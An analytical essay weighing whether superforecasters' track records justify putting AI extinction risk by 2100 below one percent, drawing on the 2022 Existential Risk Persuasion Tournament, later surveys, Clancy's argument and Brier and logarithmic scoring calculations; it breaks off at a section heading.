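# Can forecasters' track records support AI extinction estimates below one percent?

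## The 2022 tournament and the two groups' estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, who are generalists with top scores in earlier forecasting contests, and 3% among AI specialists. Those who prefer the lower figure cite the superforecasters' years of scored predictions, since most AI specialists have no comparable record.

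The choice between the two groups' estimates can decide other questions. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the economist who helped to run the tournament. In it, Luisa Rodriguez brings up Matt Clancy's attempt to work out whether scientific research does more good than harm. His results changed a great deal depending on whether he used the superforecasters' or the experts' risk estimates.

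### Where the record comes from

The term "superforecaster" comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and where it would lead, which made it hard to see what their expertise consisted of. He responded by having people state probabilities and then keeping score. The best-known of the contests that followed ran from 2011 to 2015 and was funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, scored them over a year of questions, and called roughly the top 2% superforecasters.

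The superforecasters earned their reputation on a year or two of questions that had to close soon enough to be scored. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that typical questions were about who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether a certain country would see protests. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader of the full report noted that the "short" horizons on which superforecasters have a record run from zero to two years.

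Among several thousand entrants, some will finish near the top in any one year by chance, and they should score closer to the average when the questions change. However, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that research supports the view that superforecasters stay accurate over time on short-run questions of this kind.

### What a score measures

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events is well calibrated at 20% if about ten of them happen. If twenty-five happen, the stated probabilities were far too low. But good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. A useful score also has to reward forecasters for distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

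Tetlock's tournaments used the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Under this formula, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, and any other departure from 70% also worsens it. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper."

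The logarithmic score is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a perfect score is zero and all others are negative. If a coup takes place, a forecaster who had given it 10% scores −2.3, one who had given it 1% scores −4.6, and one who had called it impossible scores minus infinity. Their Brier scores would be 0.81, 0.98 and 1, so the last two would hardly differ.

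Both rules can be applied only once the outcome is known. The institute could not wait to find out whether extinction would occur by 2100, so it had to find another way to pay people to take the question seriously.

### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and a longer post on the AI forecasts, which Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, both report 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the results Hadshar presents show that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so the two numbers must have been swapped, and there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

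The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, and had either published on their subject or worked on it in industry. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. Only about 30 of the experts were AI specialists. The 3% figure for AI extinction is the median of 29 people's estimates.

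The participants were also not random samples of the two populations. Readers of the institute's announcement noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about selection that could work in the opposite direction. Three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the risks were too small to be worth their time, and the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the dangers than spend fifty hours estimating them.

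Participants went through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update.

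The institute asked for written reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and by Karger's estimate it collected more than five million words. Everyone had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024, and could choose to answer the rest.

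The institute gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful, which was the "persuasion" in the tournament's name. It also paid for accuracy, but for dates after 2030 it rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say, so no one was paid for the accuracy of their own estimate for 2100.

### The estimates

Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from minor harm to human extinction. In the XPT, AI-caused extinction means that AI either wipes out humanity or reduces the world's population below 5,000. AI-caused catastrophe means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity (currently over 800 million people) within five years. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 10% by 2120, but he was estimating the broader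 category of existential catastrophe, which includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even if many people survive.

These are the final medians in Hadshar's post:

| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
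| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Many of the written arguments for a low extinction figure concerned the threshold of 5,000 survivors. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in tribes without outside contact, and several doubted that an AI would bother to hunt such people down. This is a reason to think extinction less likely than catastrophe, as both groups did, but it does little to explain why the groups disagree. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but their median for catastrophe is already between five and six times as high, so most of the dispute is over whether AI will kill one person in ten.

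The medians mean that half of the superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38% or more, and half of the AI experts put it at 3% or less. Anyone who cites "the superforecasters" for an estimate below one percent is citing the group's median, which alone does not show how widely its members differed.

For extinction from any cause by 2100, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figures were 20% and 9%. The specialists' estimate for nuclear extinction was also several times higher, at about 0.5% against 0.07%. The exception was natural hazards such as asteroid strikes, where the groups gave almost identical answers of around 0.004%. Karger found that agreement somewhat reassuring because it suggests that experts do not inflate every small probability. However, asteroids have left a record going back millions of years from which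 anyone can work out a rate. The agreement shows that both groups can use such a rate when they have one, but there is no such rate for AI extinction.

The superforecasters' low figure seems to have come partly from doubt that very powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has effects as profound, arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who took the survey, the median estimate rose from 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100 to 1% for human extinction by 2100 on that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' conditional median was 3% and the experts' was 7%. A reader in late 2026 who thinks AGI by 2070 is close to certain cannot use the 0.38% figure without adjustment,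 because the superforecasters' own estimate on that assumption was higher and no longer below one percent.

A single forecaster could consistently give 0.225% overall and 1% given AGI only if they put the chance of AGI by 2070 below about one in four. This need not hold for group medians, but the same group's median date for "advanced AI", which the institute defined by a list of capabilities, still seems early for so low a chance. It was 2060, against 2046 for the experts. Either the two definitions describe very different machines, or forecasters were rather unsure of some of the small probabilities they gave.

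The economic forecasts partly support the first reading. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger considered this difference a large part of the disagreement about risk. The superforecasters expected capable machines within decades, but thought regulation and slow adoption would make the effects gradual.

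### What the debate changed

The organisers had hoped that several months of paid argument would bring the groups together, but it mostly did not. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that "neither side materially moved the other's views". It also acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

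AI extinction was one of the few questions on which estimates moved noticeably. Between the private first round and the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the ratio between the medians shrank less, from twelvefold to eightfold. Karger was reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the change, partly because forecasts from people who have been talking to one another are not independent, and partly because the news of those months may have done more than the superforecasters to reassure the experts.

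Some of the arguing was poor. Karger described exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and neither made progress after that. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained of hasty notes, teammates they knew only by username, and feedback that came more than a week late. A better format might have produced agreement.

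A follow-up study makes that less likely. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two ends of the debate. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger judged that they understood each other's arguments well by the end, but their estimates barely converged. The researchers also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might settle the disagreement. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

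The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included the loss of half the world's population along with a large fall in wellbeing. At least for these sceptics, the very low estimate for 2100 largely reflected a belief about when such outcomes might happen.

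The two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so events since 2022 do not show which group forecasts better either.

### The estimates in 2026

The XPT forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and it asked about catastrophic risk again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The median estimates for a catastrophe from any cause were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

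These answers concern the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, not extinction. The 5% is therefore comparable to the AI experts' 12% from 2022, not their 3%. The drop does not show that experts have become less worried, because the panel is a different and broader group that includes economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. If the panel's experts kept the 2022 experts' four-to-one ratio between catastrophe and extinction, they would put AI extinction by 2100 at a little over 1%. This conversion is rough because it assumes that ratio for people who were answering a different question.

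The panel's estimates depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The institute's summary gives no median for the panel's superforecasters on AI-caused catastrophe. It does give their estimate for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They put the probability at 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. The superforecasters' low extinction estimates in 2022 evidently did not reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

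In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. By September, the institute had also put the catastrophe question to four leading AI models. Their median forecast was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is several times the 2.13% that human superforecasters gave in 2022.

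## The argument for trusting the forecasters with the better record

Most people who need a figure for AI extinction risk can't judge the technical arguments themselves, so they have to decide whose estimate to rely on. The case for relying on the superforecasters goes like this:

1. On questions with known outcomes, superforecasters have predicted more accurately than other people.
2. Their accuracy includes skill with small probabilities, so it means something when they say 0.4% and not 3%.
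3. This skill transfers to AI, to periods of many decades and to events without precedent.
4. The AI experts have no comparable record, and in the 2022 tournament both groups heard the same arguments.
5. So the superforecasters' lower estimate deserves more weight than the experts' higher one.

The argument requires only that superforecasters be better than the experts at turning what everyone in the debate knows into a probability, even if they know nothing about AI that the experts don't.

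### What supports the premises

Premise 1 has the most evidence. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the team that won the IARPA contest reported that its superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics two years in a row, which luck is unlikely to explain. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a cruder measure, the share of days on which a forecaster's estimate was on the correct side of 50%. Guessing would have produced 47%, the average was 75%, and the superforecasters were on the correct side almost all the time.

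How well the evidence supports the premise depends on who the "other people" are. Leech and Yagudin's (2022) review of existing studies, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple statistical models, but surprisingly little good evidence that they beat domain experts. Even the often-repeated claim that superforecasters outperform intelligence analysts with access to classified information has not been demonstrated. There is least evidence about the comparison with domain experts, which matters most here. A defender of the argument can reply that the superforecasters at least have a known track record and the experts do not, which is why the argument includes premise 4.

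The support for premise 2 is mostly that superforecasters have spent years stating exact probabilities and seeing their scores. People without that practice can be very inconsistent about small risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the experimenters asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. We can reasonably expect superforecasters to be steadier. However, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there is very little research on whether anyone forecasts well at low probabilities. Forecasts of very rare events are hard to test, because probably none of the events in any manageable set will happen.

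The variety of topics that superforecasters handled well gives premise 3 some support. AI Impacts also reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, which suggests that their advantage doesn't disappear as soon as they look further ahead. But AI Impacts warns that this may not hold for other kinds of question, since information about the weather becomes outdated in days while information about the climate lasts for decades. Also, anyone forecasting to 2100 in 2022 was looking about 95 times as far ahead as 300 days.

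Two of the tournament's organisers had doubts about the method before they began. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" of existential risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that Tetlock's method of setting a deadline and waiting does not work well when the prediction is the death of all humans. Harford sees some value in forecasting smaller losses of money or life from AI, because people can observe these and may learn something from them about the larger risks. A good record on those forecasts would support premise 3 much better than a good record on elections does.

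Another problem is specific to AI, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail there. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Alexander adds that some forecasting researchers see nothing to explain. But if the pattern is real, it probably affects the risk estimates too. The superforecasters gave a higher chance of extinction when the institute asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, so a forecaster who expects AI too late will tend to underestimate the risk by 2100.

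As for premise 4, the experts themselves do not claim to be good forecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* states that its participants have no known unusual skill at forecasting in general, and cites earlier findings that subject specialists forecast poorly. It still argues that AI researchers are well placed to improve everyone's guesses, if people read their answers alongside other evidence such as hardware trends. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, recently called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

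The second half of premise 4 is meant to answer the experts' best reply, which is that they know more about AI. If they had months to explain what they know and the superforecasters still gave 0.38%, the extra knowledge may not have been worth much. But the debate probably didn't convey that much of it, since half of the experts dropped out and some of the exchanges were poor. Karger's reason for sometimes trusting experts is that a field may be moving so fast that only people at its frontier understand it. That kind of understanding may be hard to pass on in written comments. Without a track record, outsiders also can't check how well the experts forecast, but the experts may still be good at it.

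### Three conclusions of different strength

To say that the lower estimate "deserves more weight" leaves open what a reader may then believe. There are at least three possibilities:

- The superforecasters' figure is likelier than the experts' to be the nearer one to the truth.
- The true risk is below 1%.
- The figure of 0.38% is itself about right.

Extinction by 2100 will either happen or not, so the "true risk" here means the probability that a very good reasoner would give based on all the evidence available today.

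If this probability is 1.5%, the superforecasters are wrong by 1.12 percentage points and the experts by 1.5. The argument is then correct that the superforecasters are the better source, but the risk is still above 1%. The same is true for any value between 1% and 1.69%, the halfway point between the two medians.

Measuring error by ratios closes most of this gap. By that measure, 0.38% is nearer than 3% only if the true risk is below about 1.07%, so someone who was certain that the lower figure was nearer could almost conclude that the risk is below 1%. But the argument only makes it more likely that the lower figure is nearer. If the chance of that is 60%, there is a 40% chance that the risk is above 1.07%, and perhaps far above it.

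A comparison between two groups also shows only which one makes smaller errors, and those errors may still be large. A source that is typically wrong by a factor of three on questions like this one is much better than one that is wrong by a factor of ten, but if the better source reports 0.38%, the truth could easily be 1.1%. Showing that the risk is below 1% would require evidence that the superforecasters' median is not too low by a factor of 2.6 or more. The premises provide this only if premises 2 and 3 are read very strongly, as claims that superforecasters are accurate about such risks and not just more accurate than someone else.

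The claim that 0.38% is about right needs even stronger evidence, because the true figure might be far lower. Karger thinks people may be unable to tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, in which case the real number could be well below what either group said. The risk would then be below 1%, but 0.38% would still be badly wrong. The superforecasters themselves weren't this precise, since those who answered the survey after the tournament gave a median of 0.225% for the same outcome.

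The conclusion a reader needs depends on the decision. Someone who must enter a single number in a cost-benefit calculation may need to know only which source is better. A government that wants to keep a risk under some threshold needs to know whether the risk is under it. Karger gives this as an example of when absolute levels matter.

### Clancy's defence of the superforecasters

The fullest published case for preferring the lower estimates is in Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which is about viruses rather than AI. Clancy asks whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger that terrorists or states will use it to engineer deadly pathogens. In a footnote, Clancy explains that the study leaves out AI risk partly because AI progress now comes mainly from large company labs outside academic science.

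Clancy's answer depended on which group he trusted. He used the tournament forecasts to calculate each group's implied yearly risk of extinction once such weapons become possible. The experts' figure was 0.02286%, about 143 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. With the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, that threshold rises to 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for biological risks and thinks that people who reject them bear the burden of proof. He says he lacks the expertise to judge the participants' arguments himself, which puts him in the same position as most readers. He gives three reasons for siding with the superforecasters.

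The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Clancy takes this as a sign that these participants understood the opposing arguments better.

People who worried more about AI also gave higher probabilities to asteroid strikes and other natural disasters, which have no obvious connection with AI. This suggests to Clancy that either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic. He thinks the experts are more likely to be the ones who are wrong, because someone too gloomy about catastrophes might well choose to study them, whereas he sees no reason why people too cheerful about them would enter forecasting contests and win. He adds that superforecasters who were too optimistic in general would have learned this from their scores.

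Many forecasting questions ask whether something dramatic will happen soon, and usually it doesn't. Someone who tends to expect little change will score well on these questions and will also give low estimates of extinction, whether or not those estimates are correct. On the tournament questions with known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Scoring forecasters on such questions would not correct a bias towards expecting little change, and might reward it.

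Clancy's remaining reason is the evidence on how experts and generalists have performed, which he calls "scant". It comes from studies of development projects and bioweapon attacks, and it leans slightly towards the generalists.

Putting these together, he estimates "something like a 3 in 4 chance" that the superforecasters are correct and the experts are not, especially about extinction. He then multiplies the remaining quarter by a one-half chance that dangerous weapons still depend on new discoveries in biology, and by a one-half chance that faster science would not also bring the defences sooner. The result is about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk, though he admits that "this level of precision is a bit of a fiction". He still treats 6% as too large to ignore, and recommends pursuing faster science while also funding separate work to make extinction less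 likely.

People who apply Clancy's reasoning to AI are extending it themselves, and some parts carry over better than others. The points about predicting others and about general pessimism come from the tournament's questions on extinction from all causes and on natural disasters, so they apply to AI about as well as to viruses. The evidence from development projects and bioweapon attacks hardly applies. Clancy also tried to exclude from his biological forecasts any future in which AI kills everyone or transforms the economy, and those futures are the ones that matter for AI extinction. Because top forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, 3 in 4 looks somewhat generous for AI.

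Even if we accept the figure, it fits the weakest of the three conclusions. It leaves a one-in-four chance that the experts' side is right, which is large when the question is whether the risk is below 1%. Averaging the two medians with Clancy's weights gives a risk slightly above 1%.

### Karger's refusal to choose

Clancy's estimate of 3 in 4 assumes that one of the two groups must be right. But Karger, who helped produce both sets of numbers, told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups could be wrong in either direction, and that the true figure might not lie between their estimates. For the same reason, he resisted taking a weighted average of the two. He said that his own beliefs about these risks were strong before the tournament and that the results did not change them much.

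Karger suggests running any calculation twice, once with 0.3% and once with 3%. If the decision comes out the same, it doesn't matter which group one trusts. If it changes, one should be less confident in the decision. This is sensible advice, but a decision that comes out the same at both figures is safe only if the true risk is near that range, and he himself says nobody knows whether it is. Rodriguez also pointed out that people sometimes have to pick a single number. They then need a way to decide how much the superforecasters' record should count.

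### How far a record should move an outsider

Probability theory has a standard rule for this, due to Bayes. Let S be the hypothesis that superforecasters are the more reliable group on questions like AI extinction by 2100, and let E be the hypothesis that the experts are. The rule is:

odds of S over E after seeing the record = odds before × P(record if S) / P(record if E)

The last fraction is how many times as likely the superforecasters' record is if they are the better group on this kind of question than if the experts are. An outsider with no initial preference starts at 1 to 1. If the record is three times as likely under S, the odds become 3 to 1, or Clancy's probability of 3 in 4. Someone who starts at 1 to 3, because the experts have worked on AI for years, ends at even odds. Two reasonable people who agree on how strongly the record favors the superforecasters can therefore still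 reach different conclusions about whom to believe.

The fraction can also be 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. This happens if skill at predicting elections a year ahead has nothing to do with skill at judging AI extinction. The superforecasters' record would then be like chess trophies won by one of two surgeons. That surgeon would have won them whether or not the other is better at surgery, so they shouldn't affect a patient's choice between the two.

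Most people will think the two skills overlap but won't know how much. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds on which group is better and assigns probability t to the skill transferring. If it does transfer, say there is a 90% chance that the superforecasters are the better group, and if it doesn't, the chance stays at 50%. The overall chance is then 0.9t + 0.5(1 − t), or 0.5 + 0.4t. With t at one quarter it is 60%, and to reach Clancy's 75% the outsider would have to put t at about 63%. Another thousand well-predicted elections would make premise 1 more certain but would barely change t.

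One reason to keep t modest is that the habits behind a good record may depend on the prospect of being scored. In their peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger and colleagues consider why months of debate changed so few minds. Bayesian reasoners who weighed the evidence patiently should have moved more, and they find the result less puzzling if participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded. Their evidence for this concerns the people most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But no superforecaster expected to be scored on 2100 either, so one who is scrupulous about next year's election could still be no better than anyone else at resisting a comfortable belief about the end of the century.

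Several weak reasons can also add up under the formula. Three independent reasons that each favoured the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.44 would together give a factor of 3. But Clancy's reasons may not be independent. People who are pessimistic about everything might give high estimates for asteroids and also make poor predictions about other people, because they overestimate how worried others are. Multiplying the factors for these two reasons would then count the same evidence twice.

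The two groups scored nearly the same on the tournament's resolved questions, which is an example of a fraction close to 1. That result is about as likely if the experts are the better judges of what will happen by 2100 as if the superforecasters are, so an outsider who started at even odds would still be at even odds.

The Forecasting Research Institute now makes a similar argument for leading AI models. It suggests that their forecasts could be an important input to the debate about catastrophic risk because the best models approach superforecasters in accuracy. Those models put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 several times higher than the superforecasters did in 2022. Four years of AI progress may account for much of the difference, but an outsider who goes by accuracy scores alone cannot choose between the two estimates.

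## What scores on ordinary questions show about one-percent forecasts

Premise 2 is that the superforecasters' accuracy includes skill with small probabilities. Their average scores are excellent, but an average mostly reflects questions on which a forecast can be off by many percentage points. If an event's true probability is 0.38%, a forecast of 3% is about eight times too high but off by only 2.6 percentage points.

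### How little a tail error costs

If the true probability is p and a forecaster reports q, the forecaster's Brier score will on average be worse by (q − p)² than if they had reported p. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). These are the losses for four mistakes:

| True probability | Forecast | Expected loss (Brier) | Expected loss (logarithmic) |
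|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3% | 0.0007 | 0.019 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 0.0007 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.087 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 60% for one fair coin flip raises the expected penalty by about as much as forecasting 3% for fifteen events that each have a 0.38% chance. The logarithmic score is harsher on errors near zero, and it penalizes forecasting 0.38% when the true chance is 3% about twice as heavily as forecasting 3% when it is 0.38%. But Tetlock's tournaments used the Brier score, which penalizes these two errors equally.

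Forecasting 3% when the true probability is 0.38% adds only 0.0007 to a forecaster's expected Brier score on that question. Differences in skill between forecasters are far larger. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project's data had an average Brier score of 0.093, against 0.153 for all forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a narrower gap, with scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as of October 2025. Even that gap of 0.02 is nearly thirty times as large as the 0.0007 error. If one question in ten had this error, it would add only 0.00007 to a forecaster's average. A forecaster could therefore overestimate or underestimate every small risk by a factor of eight and still be a superforecaster.

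The superforecasters all qualified with top scores, but their estimates suggest that high scorers can still disagree a lot about small probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) point out that the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates for AI extinction ran from almost zero to 1%.

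### Two forecasters who differ only below one percent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can reveal whether someone overestimates rare risks. Suppose forecaster A puts AI extinction at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better scores. A may be slightly better than B on everyday questions and still exaggerate rare risks by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions, and in both sets the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. Both forecasters know every true probability and report it, except that G never goes below 1%. They would have to answer around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better average score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit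 like G's is "empirically undetectable".

Their derivation is in a footnote. If ε is G's minimum forecast, here 0.01, then F and G differ only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below ε. On those questions, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all questions it is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. The score on a single question has a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). F's advantage is detectable only when it is much larger than this standard deviation, so N must be of order 1/ε⁴ (10⁸ questions) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (10¹² questions) for the Brier score.

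This rough calculation leaves out the constants. With them, F's average advantage is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score, and the variances are 0.25 and 0.039. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected advantage is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two forecasters' average scores. To reach that point, each forecaster must answer about two billion questions under the logarithmic score and two trillion under the Brier score, so Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are, if anything, too low.

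However, the numbers are this large mainly because F and G answer different questions. One of them may simply get an easier set, and it takes a huge number of questions for this kind of luck to average out. If they answer the same questions, they tie exactly on the 99% where they give the same forecast, and only the remaining 1% can separate them. The number of questions needed then falls dramatically:

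| Questions that F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different ones, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |
| The same ones, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same ones, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The figures in the last row are rough but give the right order of magnitude. They are rough because the calculation treats the total score as normally distributed, even though only about five of the thousand events would happen. Finding suitable questions wouldn't require knowing the true probabilities. It would be enough to collect the questions on which G forecasts 1% and F forecasts less.

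So "empirically undetectable" is too strong a description of G's habit, because asking a thousand well-chosen questions would be a lot of work but not impossible. The phrase does fit how people usually compare forecasters, by average scores that often come from different questions, few of them about very unlikely events.

A record in which none of the events happened also fits probabilities much smaller than 1%. If forecaster A said 1% and forecaster B said one in a million on the same 300 questions, and none of the events happened, the results would favour B by 20 to 1. But it would take about three million questions without an event to favour one in a billion over one in a million by the same ratio.

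### How many outcomes it takes to choose between 0.38% and 3%

The tournament's two medians are much easier to tell apart than one in a million and one in a billion. If superforecasters always gave 0.38% and experts always gave 3% on a series of independent questions of one kind, then by Bayes' rule each event that didn't happen would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.027. Each event that did happen would divide those odds by 0.03/0.0038, or about 7.9.

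If the superforecasters are right, each question raises the natural logarithm of the odds in their favour by an average of 0.0187. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3, so reaching them would take about 160 questions. If the experts are right, the average rise in their favour is 0.036 per question, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 83 questions.

These numbers are averages, and luck matters a lot when events are this rare. If the superforecasters are right, there is a 54% chance that none of the events in 160 questions happens, which would leave the odds at 71 to 1 in their favour. One event would reduce the odds to about 9 to 1, and two would make them roughly even.

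Showing that the rate is below 1% takes more questions than showing that 0.38% fits better than 3%. If the rate were 1%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in 300 questions, so seeing none would be good evidence that the rate is lower. But if the true rate is 0.38%, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of the 300 events happens. With one event, meeting the same standard takes about 470 questions in total.

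A few hundred questions is a manageable number. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) mentions more than 400 over the four years of the IARPA contest. The main obstacle is finding relevant questions, because AI extinction by 2100 is a single question with a single outcome. Forecasts about 160 unlikely coups and debt defaults could show whether superforecasters are accurate about those kinds of events, but applying the result to AI would still require premise 3.

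Questions about AI would be more relevant but less independent. Suppose forecasters were asked whether each of 160 AI models would cause a mass-casualty accident next year. The models may well have similar weaknesses and safeguards, so one fact about how they work could determine most of the outcomes. The 160 outcomes might then provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

The tournament's own short-run questions are too few to help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of them. Even if superforecasters had given each of the 38 events a 0.38% chance, experts had given each 3%, and none had happened, the odds in favour of the superforecasters would be less than 3 to 1.

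### What the superforecasters' record contains at the low end

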